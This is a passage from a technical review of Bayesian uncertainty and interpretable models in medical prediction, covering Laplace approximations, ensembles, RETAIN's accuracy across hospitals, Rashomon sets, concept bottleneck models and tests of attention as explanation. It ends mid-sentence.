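Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, present an older method as the simplest of all. The first step is ordinary training with weight decay, which is mathematically the same as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The trained weights ŵ are then a peak of the posterior. The second step measures how sharply the training loss curves around that peak, which gives a matrix H of second derivatives. The third step treats the posterior as a bell curve around ŵ:

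p(w|D) ≈ N(ŵ, H⁻¹)

If there is a single weight and the second derivative of the loss is 4, the variance is 1/4 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If the second derivative is 0.04, the standard deviation is 5. The loss is then nearly flat, which means the data hardly restrict the weight.

For RETAIN's embedding matrix, H would have about 6.2 billion entries. Designers therefore keep only the diagonal of H or blocks along it, or they apply the method to the last layer and leave all other weights fixed. RETAIN's last layer has 128 weights and a bias, so H would be only 129 by 129, but the result would not include any uncertainty about the embeddings and the attention.

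Daxberger and colleagues note that the method works on a network somebody else has trained, even one downloaded from the internet. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software package for the method, calls it a post-hoc way to turn standard networks into Bayesian ones. By the criterion of Gao and colleagues, though, the method counts as ante-hoc if the sampled weights lie on the computation path. They do if the hospital acts on the averaged prediction, but not if it keeps the original network's risk estimate and only displays the spread beside it.

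### Deep ensembles and whether they are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks, five by default, from different random starting weights and average their predicted probabilities. Each network trains on the whole dataset in a different random order. Giving each network a random sample of the data instead made the results worse.

They offered the ensemble as a non-Bayesian alternative. They say Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting in the model class is right, and spreads probability across settings only until the data identify it. An ensemble keeps combining its members however much data there is, which may help when no single setting is right.

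Wilson and Izmailov disagree, arguing that averaging over settings makes a method Bayesian and that an ensemble is a rough way to compute the average. A good estimate of the average doesn't require faithful samples from the posterior. A few networks from different regions can do better than many samples around one peak, because samples from the same region tend to give similar predictions.

Wild and colleagues derive both kinds of method from a single problem, which is to find the distribution Q over weights that minimises

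∫ loss(w) dQ(w) + λ D(Q, P)

where P is a reference distribution and D penalises distance from it. With the negative log-likelihood as the loss, the KL divergence as D and λ = 1, the solution is the ordinary posterior and P is the prior. Other methods correspond to other penalties or other ways of searching. This makes the relationship precise, but it does not turn five separately trained networks into samples from the posterior. To a doctor who wants to see a spread of predictions the label hardly matters. It matters more to the claim that Bayesian networks are transparent because of their priors, since nobody has to write down a prior to train an ensemble.

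### Two patients with the same risk

The sampled predictions also allow a split between uncertainty from too little data (epistemic) and uncertainty from noise in the data (aleatoric). The usual measure is entropy, which for a risk p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at 50 percent. The unit is the nat. If S sampled networks predict risks p₁ to p_S with average p̄, then

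total uncertainty = H(p̄)

aleatoric uncertainty = (1/S) Σ H(pₛ)

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

The last quantity is the mutual information between the patient's outcome and the weights. It measures how much, on average, we would learn from the outcome about which weights are right.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Four sampled risks | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 |
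| Average risk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0 | 0.49 |

Both patients have a predicted risk of 50 percent, and an ordinary network might give the same figure for each. For patient A, every plausible setting of the weights gives a risk of 50 percent, so training on more records of the same kind would not make the prediction more certain. For patient B, some sampled networks predict a risk near 0 and others a risk near 100 percent. Data on more patients like B would show which prediction is right.

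Aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the record contains. A blood test that the hospital never recorded might separate the half of patients like A who will fall ill from the half who will not. Zero epistemic uncertainty does not prove that the estimate is right, since all four networks learned from the same records and may share the same mistake. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the approximation, since a single ordinary network would have zero epistemic uncertainty for every patient.

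When the output is a measurement, variance can replace entropy. The total variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. If two networks forecast glucose levels of 100 and 140, each with a standard deviation of 10, noise contributes 100 to the variance and disagreement contributes 400. The total variance is 500, which gives a standard deviation of about 22.

### Whether uncertainty is an explanation

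*An overview of deep learning in medical imaging focusing on MRI* (2018) discusses Bayesian deep learning under "Interpretability, trust and safety", as another way to make networks more trustworthy. There is a good practical case for this. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that when a model is uncertain about an input, such as a postcode that a letter-sorting machine can't read, it should be passed to a person. A doctor who knew that patient B's 50 percent was an average of 5 and 95 would disregard the figure and investigate further.

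A prior does not make a network transparent, although some argue that it states the designer's assumptions openly. The usual prior assumes only that each weight is likely to be near zero. A doctor can't judge whether this suits heart failure, because the predictions it favours depend on the whole network. Blundell and colleagues used a mixture of a wide and a narrow bell curve, but they chose its settings by how well the model performed on held-out data, so their prior did not express a belief about the subject either. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warn that a prior chosen for convenience can produce unreasonable uncertainties. Most black-box networks already make the same assumption about their weights, because they are trained with weight decay, which amounts to a bell-shaped prior.

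Bykov and colleagues' objection that Bayesian networks lack explanations of individual predictions therefore still holds. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), on predicting ocean dynamics, also treats expressing uncertainty and explaining a network's skill as separate problems. It applies explanation techniques to a Bayesian network to explain its skill.

### Heatmaps from many networks

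Bykov and colleagues draw networks from the posterior, make a heatmap for each one and summarise the heatmaps, most simply by averaging them. They proved that for some heatmap methods, the average map is also the explanation of the averaged prediction. They add an "intersection" map, which takes the 5th percentile at each pixel and so highlights only what 95 percent of the networks treat as important. They also add a "union" map, which takes the 95th percentile and includes what only a few of the networks rely on.

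Bykov and colleagues tested these maps on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, where only the digit should matter. With an ensemble of 100 networks, 99.99 percent of the positive relevance in the intersection maps lay on the digit, compared with 94 percent for the average maps and 77 percent for the union maps. The union maps covered the digit more completely. With the Laplace approximation, the intersection maps scored 78 percent, below the average maps' 85 percent, so the intersection method was not the most precise for every posterior, although the paper calls its precision overwhelmingly the best.

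A test on slides of lung tissue compared the maps with cancer cells that experts had marked. The AUC, the chance that a cancer pixel ranks above a non-cancer pixel, was 0.66 for the average map and 0.72 for a union map at the 99th percentile. This gain is modest, given that scores varied by about 0.17 from image to image. Both tests measure whether the highlights fall where an expert would look, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

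A more convincing use was to check a known flaw. Many horse pictures in a standard image collection carry a watermark, and earlier research had found that a network used it to recognise horses. The watermark appeared in the intersection map, so nearly all the sampled networks relied on it. A single heatmap could not have shown whether other networks relied on it too.

These heatmaps are still post-hoc explanations. Bayesian inference adds error bars to them, but how faithful each map is depends on the heatmap method, as it does for an ordinary network.

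### Networks that agree on the answer and differ in their reasons

Measuring uncertainty about a prediction can miss uncertainty about the reasons for it. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, studied a network that identifies faults in electricity supply from a voltage signal. They drew three networks from its Laplace posterior and gave them a signal with both a flicker and a sag, a temporary drop in voltage. All three classified it correctly, with similar predictive entropy. To find the reasons, the researchers blanked out one cycle of the signal at a time and mapped how far the probability of the correct class fell. The maps differed in whether they attributed the classification to the flicker, the sag or both.

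The same could happen with medical records. Suppose one sampled network gives valve disease a contribution of 1.44 and an arrhythmia 0.13, and another swaps the two values. With a bias of −1, both predict a risk of 64 percent, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. The average explanation gives each diagnosis a contribution of about 0.79, which matches neither network. A doctor would need to see how much both the contributions and the risk vary across the sampled networks.

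Even when a model's contributions are exact, averaging them over sampled networks gives contributions that add up to the average score, not to the score that matches the average risk. If two networks predict risks of 5 and 50 percent, the average risk is 27.5 percent, but the average score corresponds to a risk of 19 percent.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define the "explanation distribution" for any approximate posterior and any attribution method: draw a network, explain its prediction, and repeat. For a suitable summary of S such explanations, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error is no larger than

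W₁(P, Q) + D √(ln(2/δ) / 2S)

The first term is the distance between the explanations under the true posterior P and those under the approximation Q. The second comes from drawing only S networks, and D is the range of possible explanations. If D is 1 and δ is 0.05, the second term is 0.14 with 100 networks and 0.014 with 10,000. Drawing more networks does not shrink the first term, and estimating it would require a trustworthy reference for the true posterior, which researchers usually lack.

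A method such as LIME also adds randomness. Chen and colleagues show that the total variance is the sum of a part due to the model and a part due to the explainer. In their experiments, they ran LIME once per sampled network, so they could not separate the two parts. A built-in split such as RETAIN's has no variance from an explainer, because the weights and the record determine every contribution.

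In tests on 15 kinds of power disturbance, averaging the maps of an ensemble located the disturbance better than a single network's map did, though the gain depended on the type of disturbance. *Bayes-PD* (2026), on predicting how strongly protein sequences bind, compares four ways of combining attributions from 100 posterior samples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes a principled framework as an open problem and raises the question of what the distribution of a single feature's attribution should mean.

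### Finding the source of the uncertainty

Other researchers explain the uncertainty itself. *Getting a CLUE* (2020) looks for changes to an input that would make a Bayesian network's prediction less uncertain. For patient B, such a method might show that most of the uncertainty would disappear without one unusual diagnosis. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) gives each feature a share of the uncertainty based on how badly a model reconstructs its value. A second version multiplies that share by the feature's importance to the prediction. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) finds that studies test such methods in very different ways, most often by altering the top-ranked features and checking whether the uncertainty changes.

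In a linear model, no separate method is necessary to find the uncertainty of a feature's contribution to a prediction. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) shows this with Bayesian linear regression. The contribution is the feature's weight times its distance from a baseline. That distance is fixed, so the contribution's standard deviation is the weight's standard deviation times the size of the distance. If the weight is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the feature is 4 units above the baseline, the contribution is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4.

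### Additive models with error bands

*Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues, 2023) extends this to neural additive models, in which a separate small network computes each feature's curve. Each network has its own prior, whose width sets how strongly that feature can affect the prediction. Training adjusts the widths to maximise an approximation of p(D), and a very narrow prior flattens the feature's curve to zero. A doctor can therefore tell from the prior's width whether the feature affects the prediction at all.

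After training, they apply a Laplace approximation with a separate block of H for each feature. The variance of the score, before it becomes a probability, is then a sum over features:

Var[f(x)] = Σ Var[f_d(x_d)]

Suppose age contributes 0.8 to a patient's score (standard deviation 0.1), heart rate contributes 0.4 (0.2), and temperature contributes 0.6 (0.9). The variances are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.81, so temperature accounts for 94 percent of the total variance. The range within two standard deviations of temperature's contribution is −1.2 to 2.4, so it is unclear from the data whether this temperature raises or lowers the risk. This uncertainty is epistemic, which probably means that few patients in the training data had such a temperature. Taking the patient's temperature again would not reduce the uncertainty unless the reading changed.

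Bouchiat and colleagues tested the model on predicting deaths in intensive care, using data from 14,960 patients. Its AUC was 0.796, compared with 0.776 for the plain additive model and 0.806 for LightGBM, a strong black box built from decision trees. Adding terms for ten pairs of features raised the Bayesian model's AUC to 0.802. Its curves were smoother than the plain model's, and its error bands were wider where there were few patients. On an artificial dataset with one irrelevant feature, the Bayesian model gave that feature no effect, while the plain model fitted noise.

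For one patient in a second intensive-care dataset, the Bayesian model produced a much shorter list of risk factors than the plain model, partly because Bouchiat and colleagues filtered its list more strictly. They left out features whose uncertainty bands included zero, whereas for the plain model, which had no such bands, they left out only very small contributions.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that people usually draw the curves from a sample of input values and can miss a sharp dip between two points. A reader might then conclude that one feature guarantees a positive prediction even though a small change in another would reverse it. To prevent this, they use software that proves bounds on each curve, which is practical because each small network has only one input.

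Correlated features cause a subtler problem. In the intensive-care data, the Bayesian model's curve for bicarbonate, a blood measurement, was flat because the anion gap, which depends on bicarbonate, already captured the risk. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from the flat curve that bicarbonate has no bearing on survival.

The error bands can mislead in the same situation, because separate blocks ignore any link between the features. Bouchiat and colleagues acknowledge that the true posterior may contain such links. Suppose two features have one weight each and H has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, as it might for two measurements that nearly duplicate each other. Inverting the whole matrix gives each weight a standard deviation of 2.3, because the data barely separate the effects of the two features, whereas treating the blocks separately gives 1.0. For a patient with a value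 of 1 on both features, the separate blocks would give the total score a standard deviation of 1.4 instead of the correct 1.0. The model would therefore overstate the uncertainty of the score, while the bands on the two reasons would be less than half as wide as they should be.

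## What interpretability costs in accuracy

Every design that makes a model interpretable also restricts it, which could make its predictions worse. RETAIN has to keep its embedding linear, for example, and an additive model leaves out most interactions between features. Choi and colleagues wrote that using models in medicine typically meant choosing between accurate black boxes and less accurate models that doctors could interpret. They designed RETAIN to avoid this choice and compared it with models of both kinds.

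### The 2016 heart-failure experiment

The records came from Sutter Health, a health system in California. Choi and colleagues selected 28,903 controls for the 3,884 patients with heart failure, up to ten for each patient. The controls were of similar age and the same sex as the patient, and came from the same location. Each model received the codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis, or before the same date for the controls. The researchers trained the models on 75 percent of the patients, used 10 percent to choose settings and tested on the remaining 15 percent, about 4,900 people.

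| Model | Input | AUC | Passes over the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Count of each code | 0.7900 | – |
| Simple neural network | Count of each code | 0.8256 | – |
| Recurrent network with standard attention | Visits in order | 0.8624 | 15 |
| Plain recurrent network | Visits in order | 0.8706 | 10 |
| RETAIN | Visits in order | 0.8705 | 30 |

The simple network used the same counts as logistic regression, so its lead of 0.036 came from combining them in more complicated ways. RETAIN's further lead of 0.045 probably came mostly from the order of the visits, which the counts leave out.

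RETAIN and the plain recurrent network had nearly the same AUC, each with a standard error of about 0.008. If those errors were independent, the results would be compatible with a true difference of 0.02 in either direction. The margin is probably narrower because both models ranked the same patients, but Choi and colleagues did not report a standard error for the difference. They estimated the errors by resampling the test results 10,000 times, which measures how much the AUC varies with the choice of test patients but not how much it would change if they retrained the model.

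RETAIN needed about three times as many passes over the training data as the plain network. A pass took 10.8 seconds, so training took about five and a half minutes instead of under two. The extra time hardly matters for a model of this size.

The experiment shows that a model whose output can be split exactly among its inputs can match a recurrent network on one disease in one health system. Since the test patients came from the same system as the training patients, it does not show how RETAIN would perform where doctors use codes differently. The 18 months of records ran right up to the diagnosis, so some doctors may already have suspected heart failure and ordered tests or drugs for it. That would make the task easier for every model than predicting the disease years ahead.

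### RETAIN at other hospitals

In 2018, researchers tested RETAIN on a much larger set of records from nearly 400 hospitals, with over 150,000 heart-failure patients and more than a million controls. Its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression, so its lead was less than half as large as at Sutter Health. Accuracy also varied between hospitals and patient groups. When the researchers trained RETAIN at one hospital and used it at others, its AUC fell by about 3.6 percent, which is about as large as its lead over logistic regression, although logistic regression might lose accuracy too.

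RETAIN's lead was smaller still for preterm birth. AlSaad and colleagues used data on 222,436 deliveries at about 300 centres. Predictions were most accurate when made one month before delivery using only records from the pregnancy, which were available for 168,932 deliveries. In that setting, RETAIN's AUC was 0.795, compared with 0.790 for a simple network that only counted codes. Either the order of visits added little, or RETAIN did not make good use of it. They counted the month back from the actual delivery date, which no doctor knows in advance, though they cite earlier work that got similar results using gestational age.

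In *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) used RETAIN to predict liver cancer in people with fatty liver disease and examined how much the predictions depend on the last months before a diagnosis. Only 272 of their 220,838 patients developed the cancer, so they first trained the model on 57,691 other people, 8,702 of whom had it. RETAIN's AUC was 0.966 when they hid the last six months of each record and 0.906 when they hid the last four years.

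Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of information about how patients changed over time. But the hidden years may also have contained early signs of the cancer, and hiding four years shortened the average history from 7.2 years to 2.9. The test cannot separate these causes. Whatever the cause, an AUC near 0.97 overstates how well the model could predict the cancer several years ahead.

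RETAIN also had an AUC about 0.1 higher than DeepHit, a neural network for predicting survival times. But DeepHit received only the information available when the fatty liver disease first appeared, while RETAIN also received the later visits. Without the last four years of data, RETAIN's accuracy fell to a level Li and colleagues call comparable to DeepHit's. The comparison therefore shows the value of the later visits, but gives little evidence about whether RETAIN's interpretable structure reduces accuracy.

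RETAIN transferred poorly between the sexes. With two years of data hidden, the AUC for women was 0.927 when the model was trained on women and 0.834 when it was trained on men. Training on both sexes gave the best results for each.

### One comparison with a doctor

Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Postoperative Hospital Stays Using Nursing Narratives*, used RETAIN to predict which patients would stay in hospital for ten days or more after ovarian cancer surgery. The input was standardised nursing notes from the first three days. The model's AUC was 0.76 on 64 test patients and 0.81 on 34 later patients from the same hospital. A gynaecological oncologist with 15 years of experience read the medical notes for those 34 patients and had an AUC of 0.58.

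The rates that Han and colleagues report imply that only nine of the 34 patients had a long stay, so the apparently large gap is based on few cases. RETAIN and the oncologist each identified four of the nine. The oncologist also wrongly predicted a long stay for seven other patients, and RETAIN for none.

Part of the gap comes from how AUC is calculated. The oncologist gave a yes or no for each patient, and the AUC of a yes-or-no prediction is the average of the shares of long and short stays identified correctly, (0.44 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.58. RETAIN's AUC of 0.81 was calculated from its full range of scores. If Han and colleagues had also reduced those scores to a yes or no, RETAIN's AUC would have been 0.72, still better than the oncologist's, but the comparison rests on one doctor and 34 patients.

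Testing on the 34 patients shows whether the model works for later admissions, but not whether it works at another hospital. The 0.76 may also be too high, because Han and colleagues chose the final model by its AUC on the same 64 patients.

### Newer models score higher but give up the exact split

Measuring how much accuracy RETAIN loses by being interpretable requires a comparison with a black box on the same patients, not just with a simple model such as logistic regression. Rongali, Rose and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, using models to predict which of 7,537 intensive-care patients would die. With diagnoses alone, RETAIN had an AUC of 0.82, against 0.83 for an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. With drugs and laboratory results included, RETAIN reached 0.86. The researchers' own LSTM model, which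 also learned how the three kinds of data relate to one another, reached 0.89, and 0.88 without that addition.

| Task | Simple model | RETAIN | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, Sutter Health | 0.79 | 0.87 | – |
| Heart failure, nearly 400 hospitals | 0.79 | 0.82 | – |
| Death of intensive-care patients | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Preterm birth | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.822 |

The newer model for preterm birth, PredictPTB, is AlSaad and colleagues' simplified version of RETAIN. They suggest it is more accurate because it has fewer parameters and is less likely to overfit. But PredictPTB also lacks RETAIN's exact split of a prediction into contributions from each input, and some of the improvement may have come from giving that up.

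*TA-RNN* (Al Olaimat and Bozdag, 2024) also reports a higher AUC than RETAIN's for predicting death in intensive care. The model adds the time since the previous visit to each visit's data and keeps separate attention weights for visits and features. However, a multilayer network turns the weighted sum into a prediction, so the prediction can't be split exactly into contributions from each input either.

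All three models that outperformed RETAIN on the same patients therefore lack the property that makes its explanations exact. Each also differs from RETAIN in several other ways, so this doesn't prove that the exact split caused the difference in performance. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to change only RETAIN's linear embedding or its linear output layer. On the present evidence, a reasonable guess is that using RETAIN lowers AUC by 0.01 to 0.03.

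The gap between RETAIN and the best health-record models may be larger. *Use of artificial intelligence for detecting left ventricular dysfunction* (2025), a review, found that most AI models for heart failure had an AUC of about 0.8, similar to conventional risk models. The exception, with 0.93, was BEHRT, which applies a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to health records. BEHRT and RETAIN were tested on different patients, so the difference between 0.93 and RETAIN's 0.87 does not show how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable. But RETAIN is now mainly useful as a baseline, and a hospital choosing a model today cannot assume that the tie of 2016 still holds.

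### Why a simple model might lose nothing

Rudin's case against black boxes is based on faithfulness. It would be much harder to accept if interpretable models missed many more patients, so Rudin also argues that they are often as accurate as black boxes.

Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, adapt a formula from Rudin's group that helps to show what is at issue. To train an interpretable model, we look for the model f that minimises

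(1/n) Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + C × penalty(f)

subject to a constraint, such as a limit on the number of features. The first term measures how badly f fits the n training cases, the penalty grows as f becomes harder to interpret, and C sets how much accuracy we would trade for interpretability.

The constraint and the penalty cannot improve the fit to the training data, because a search without them could have found the same model. But they can improve accuracy on new patients by preventing the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data. So mathematics alone cannot show whether interpretability reduces accuracy in use.

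Rudin set out the argument to Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. Many datasets allow a large number of models that are about equally accurate but otherwise very different. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L* is the lowest loss that any model achieves, the Rashomon set contains every model with

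loss(f) ≤ L* + ε

where ε is a difference too small to care about. If the set is large, some of its members are probably simple. Others may meet further requirements, such as fairness between groups.

Noise in the data helps make the set large. Suppose a complicated rule correctly identifies who is prone to a disease, and a simple rule agrees with it for 95 percent of patients. If the outcome always followed the complicated rule, that rule would be right 100 percent of the time and the simple rule 95 percent. Now suppose that chance reverses the outcome for 30 percent of patients. The complicated rule is then right 70 percent of the time and the simple rule 68 percent. In a test on 200 patients, they would disagree about ten. The complicated rule would be right about seven and the simple rule about three, a difference that could easily be luck.

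Rudin says her group has proved, under very general conditions, that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. In the example, however, the gap shrinks to two points but does not disappear, and a large enough study would detect it. RETAIN still outperformed logistic regression with data on more than a million people, so noise did not erase that difference.

A Rashomon set, the group of models that predict about equally well, can be large and still not contain a model simple enough for a doctor to work through by hand. At Sutter Health, RETAIN and the plain recurrent network had AUCs within 0.001 of each other, while logistic regression was 0.08 lower. If we ignore differences of up to 0.01, the set includes RETAIN, whose predictions can be split exactly into contributions from each input, but excludes logistic regression, the only one of the three that a doctor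 could work through by hand.

Rudin would probably answer that the logistic regression had poor inputs. As Laub and colleagues summarise her position, interpretable models can match black boxes when the data are well prepared and the features are meaningful. Choi and colleagues gave logistic regression only the total count of each code. They could also have included features such as the number of days since the last heart diagnosis or whether a symptom was becoming more frequent. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap such features would have closed.

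Interpretability can also help people improve the data. Rudin worked with the energy company Con Edison on predicting faults in New York's power grid, using confusing repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. A black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above that of the black boxes. This is a good reason to start with a model that experts can criticise, but it does not show that a simple model would still be more accurate if both kinds were trained on the corrected data.

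The Rashomon effect allows a hospital to choose an interpretable model, but it also limits what the hospital can conclude from that model. A variable that is important in one accurate model may be unimportant in another, so the chosen model's contributions may not reveal which diagnoses really matter for the disease. Rudin therefore recommends looking at the whole set of accurate models to see which variables matter in all of them, in some or in none.

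### Where the argument works best

The argument that interpretability need not reduce accuracy has the most support for tabular data, where each input is already something people understand, such as age or heart rate. Laub and colleagues built an additive model for insurance pricing, with a small neural network for each feature and for selected pairs of features. They used penalties to limit the number of terms and smooth the curves, and could require a curve to only rise or only fall. On artificial and real insurance data, the model was more accurate in most cases than the other methods tested, which included standard actuarial models and black boxes.

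A 2023 study by Wang and colleagues found that interpretable models predicted criminal reoffending as well as black boxes did. Bouchiat and colleagues' additive model for intensive care nearly matched a strong black box.

These models are more flexible than logistic regression. At Sutter Health, even the simple neural network beat logistic regression on the same counts, so a model with one fixed weight per input can be too simple. Giving each input its own curve, and adding terms for a few pairs of inputs, may recover most of the lost accuracy while keeping the model simple enough for a person to inspect. Researchers usually run these comparisons to promote their own model, and may put less effort into tuning the others.

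### Images and five concepts

A pixel means nothing by itself, so an additive model with one curve per pixel would be neither accurate nor readable. An interpretable image model first has to learn meaningful features. Noise may also help interpretable models less with images, since people rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a radio. In the interview with Scallan, Rudin's examples of problems where black boxes have no advantage were loans, criminal risk and health care, not recognizing everyday objects.

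Concept bottleneck models are one kind of model built to be interpretable. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) argues that earlier versions lost accuracy because people or language models chose the concepts in advance. Some of those concepts were useless for the task, and others, such as "warm to the touch" for a skin lesion, were not visible.

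De Santis and colleagues instead take the concepts from a black box that has already learned the task. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, converts the black box's internal numbers into a list in which only a few entries are active for any image. The language model GPT-4.1 compares ten images that strongly activate an entry with ten that do not, and proposes a name for the difference. It then labels up to about 1,000 images for whether that concept is present. A new layer learns to recognise the concepts from these labels, and a linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores. Each concept contributes its score times a weight, much like a term in RETAIN's sum.

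| Percentage of images classified correctly | Black box | Best earlier bottleneck, five concepts | New model, five concepts | New model, average for limits of 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.67 | 69.12 | 73.70 | 74.18 |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 79.37 | 64.55 | 72.75 | 75.51 |
| 1,000 classes in ImageNet | 76.15 | 62.20 | 72.18 | 73.64 |

The new model clearly improves on earlier bottlenecks, but with five concepts it is still three percentage points less accurate than a black-box model on birds, four on ImageNet and nearly seven on skin lesions. On about 1,500 test images of lesions, that is roughly 100 more mistakes. In MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, De Santis says, "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours." The black boxes in the comparison were ResNets, a design from 2015, so the gap to today's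 best image classifiers is larger.

The figure of five concepts is an average, though MIT News describes it as the limit for each prediction. De Santis and colleagues rank the concepts by the size of their contributions and count how many are needed to reach 95 percent of the total. They then adjust the model until this count averages five over all images and classes. Some predictions therefore depend on more than five concepts, and smaller contributions make up the remaining 5 percent.

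The limit matters because a bottleneck's concept scores can carry information about the answer that is unrelated to the concepts' names, a problem known as leakage. To detect it, De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words. One earlier bottleneck still matched the black box's accuracy on bird images, with an average of only about 1.5 "concepts" per prediction. Its designers had marked each concept as present only in images of the classes assigned to it, so learning the concept was nearly the same as learning the class.

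In the new model, real concepts beat random words when the limit was between three and five, but random words did about as well when it was ten or more. The higher accuracies in the last column of the table are therefore poor evidence that interpretability sacrifices little accuracy, because some of that accuracy comes from information that the concept names do not describe. Even under a strict limit, random words did far better than guessing, so the loss of three to seven points may underestimate how much accuracy a bottleneck would lose if it used only its named concepts.

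The explanation is also incomplete. The final sum is easy to follow, but the step from image to concepts is still a black box. In one case, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in a skin lesion and predicted a type of cancer. Setting that concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis. A doctor could spot and correct such a mistake but still not know why the model detected the nests.

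*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) changes how concept bottleneck models are trained, so that the concepts carry less information about the image in general but keep what is relevant to the class. In tests with six kinds of bottleneck on three image datasets, this reduced leakage, raised accuracy and closed much, though not all, of the accuracy gap with black boxes. That suggests part of the usual loss comes from how people train bottlenecks and could be avoided.

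*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the approach to text and to images combined with text. It reports that earlier methods for improving concept detection or reducing leakage typically lowered accuracy. Its model penalises leakage directly and replaces the fixed weights of the last layer with learned curves, which gave the best balance of accuracy, concept detection and leakage among the methods compared. The curves are somewhat harder to read than a list of weights. How much accuracy interpretable models lose therefore remains in dispute for text as well.

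### The cost of Bayesian methods

The main drawback of Bayesian methods is extra computing time, which depends on the approximation. Training an ensemble of five RETAIN models on Choi and colleagues' 2016 machine would take about 27 minutes instead of five and a half, and each prediction would take five times as long. With Monte Carlo dropout, 100 runs would raise the time to score all 4,900 test patients from 0.63 seconds to about a minute. Variational inference doubles the number of parameters, while a Laplace approximation of the last layer adds very little. The extra computation is trivial for a model of RETAIN's size, but running a very large network five times for every prediction may be impractical. Accuracy can rise or fall. Bouchiat and colleagues' Bayesian additive model was more accurate than the non-Bayesian version, whereas variational inference can miss real patterns when there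 are few patients. A Laplace approximation leaves accuracy unchanged if the hospital keeps the original network's prediction.

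## Experiments on whether attention weights explain predictions

If a large attention weight means that an input was important, the input should also look important by other measures, such as how much deleting it changes the prediction. Moving the weight to a different input should also change the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both expectations in *Attention is not Explanation*. They list the RETAIN paper by Choi and colleagues among the works that present attention as a source of interpretability, but they did not test RETAIN itself.

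### Attention compared with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained models on seven binary classification tasks, on question answering, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the classification tasks used hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words each. In one, the model predicted whether the patient had a diagnosis code for diabetes, and in the other, whether the patient's anaemia was chronic or acute.

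The main model read each text in both directions with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, so the hidden state for each word could carry information from every other word. The model used attention to combine these states and passed the result to a final layer. A simpler comparison model processed each word's embedding separately, so no information passed between words before the attention step.

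In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance. The first was the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each word when the attention weights stay fixed. The second was the change in the output after deleting the word and rerunning the whole model. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that about 70 percent of pairs agree, and unrelated rankings have a τ near 0.

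| Task | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and deletion | Simple model: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

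The ranges cover results for both possible answers. Some of the LSTM's highest correlations were on the hospital notes, but even there attention and deletion ranked more than a quarter of the word pairs in opposite orders.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that some of the disagreement could be noise, because most words in a long text hardly matter and their ranking by importance is close to random. But noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and deletion. Noise also doesn't explain why attention matched the other measures so much better in the simple model. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the disagreement, because each of its weights applies to a mixture of words but is displayed on a single word.

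### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was tiny for many texts, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. For one film review, the predicted probability of being positive was 0.01, with most of the attention on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by 0.006.

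They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

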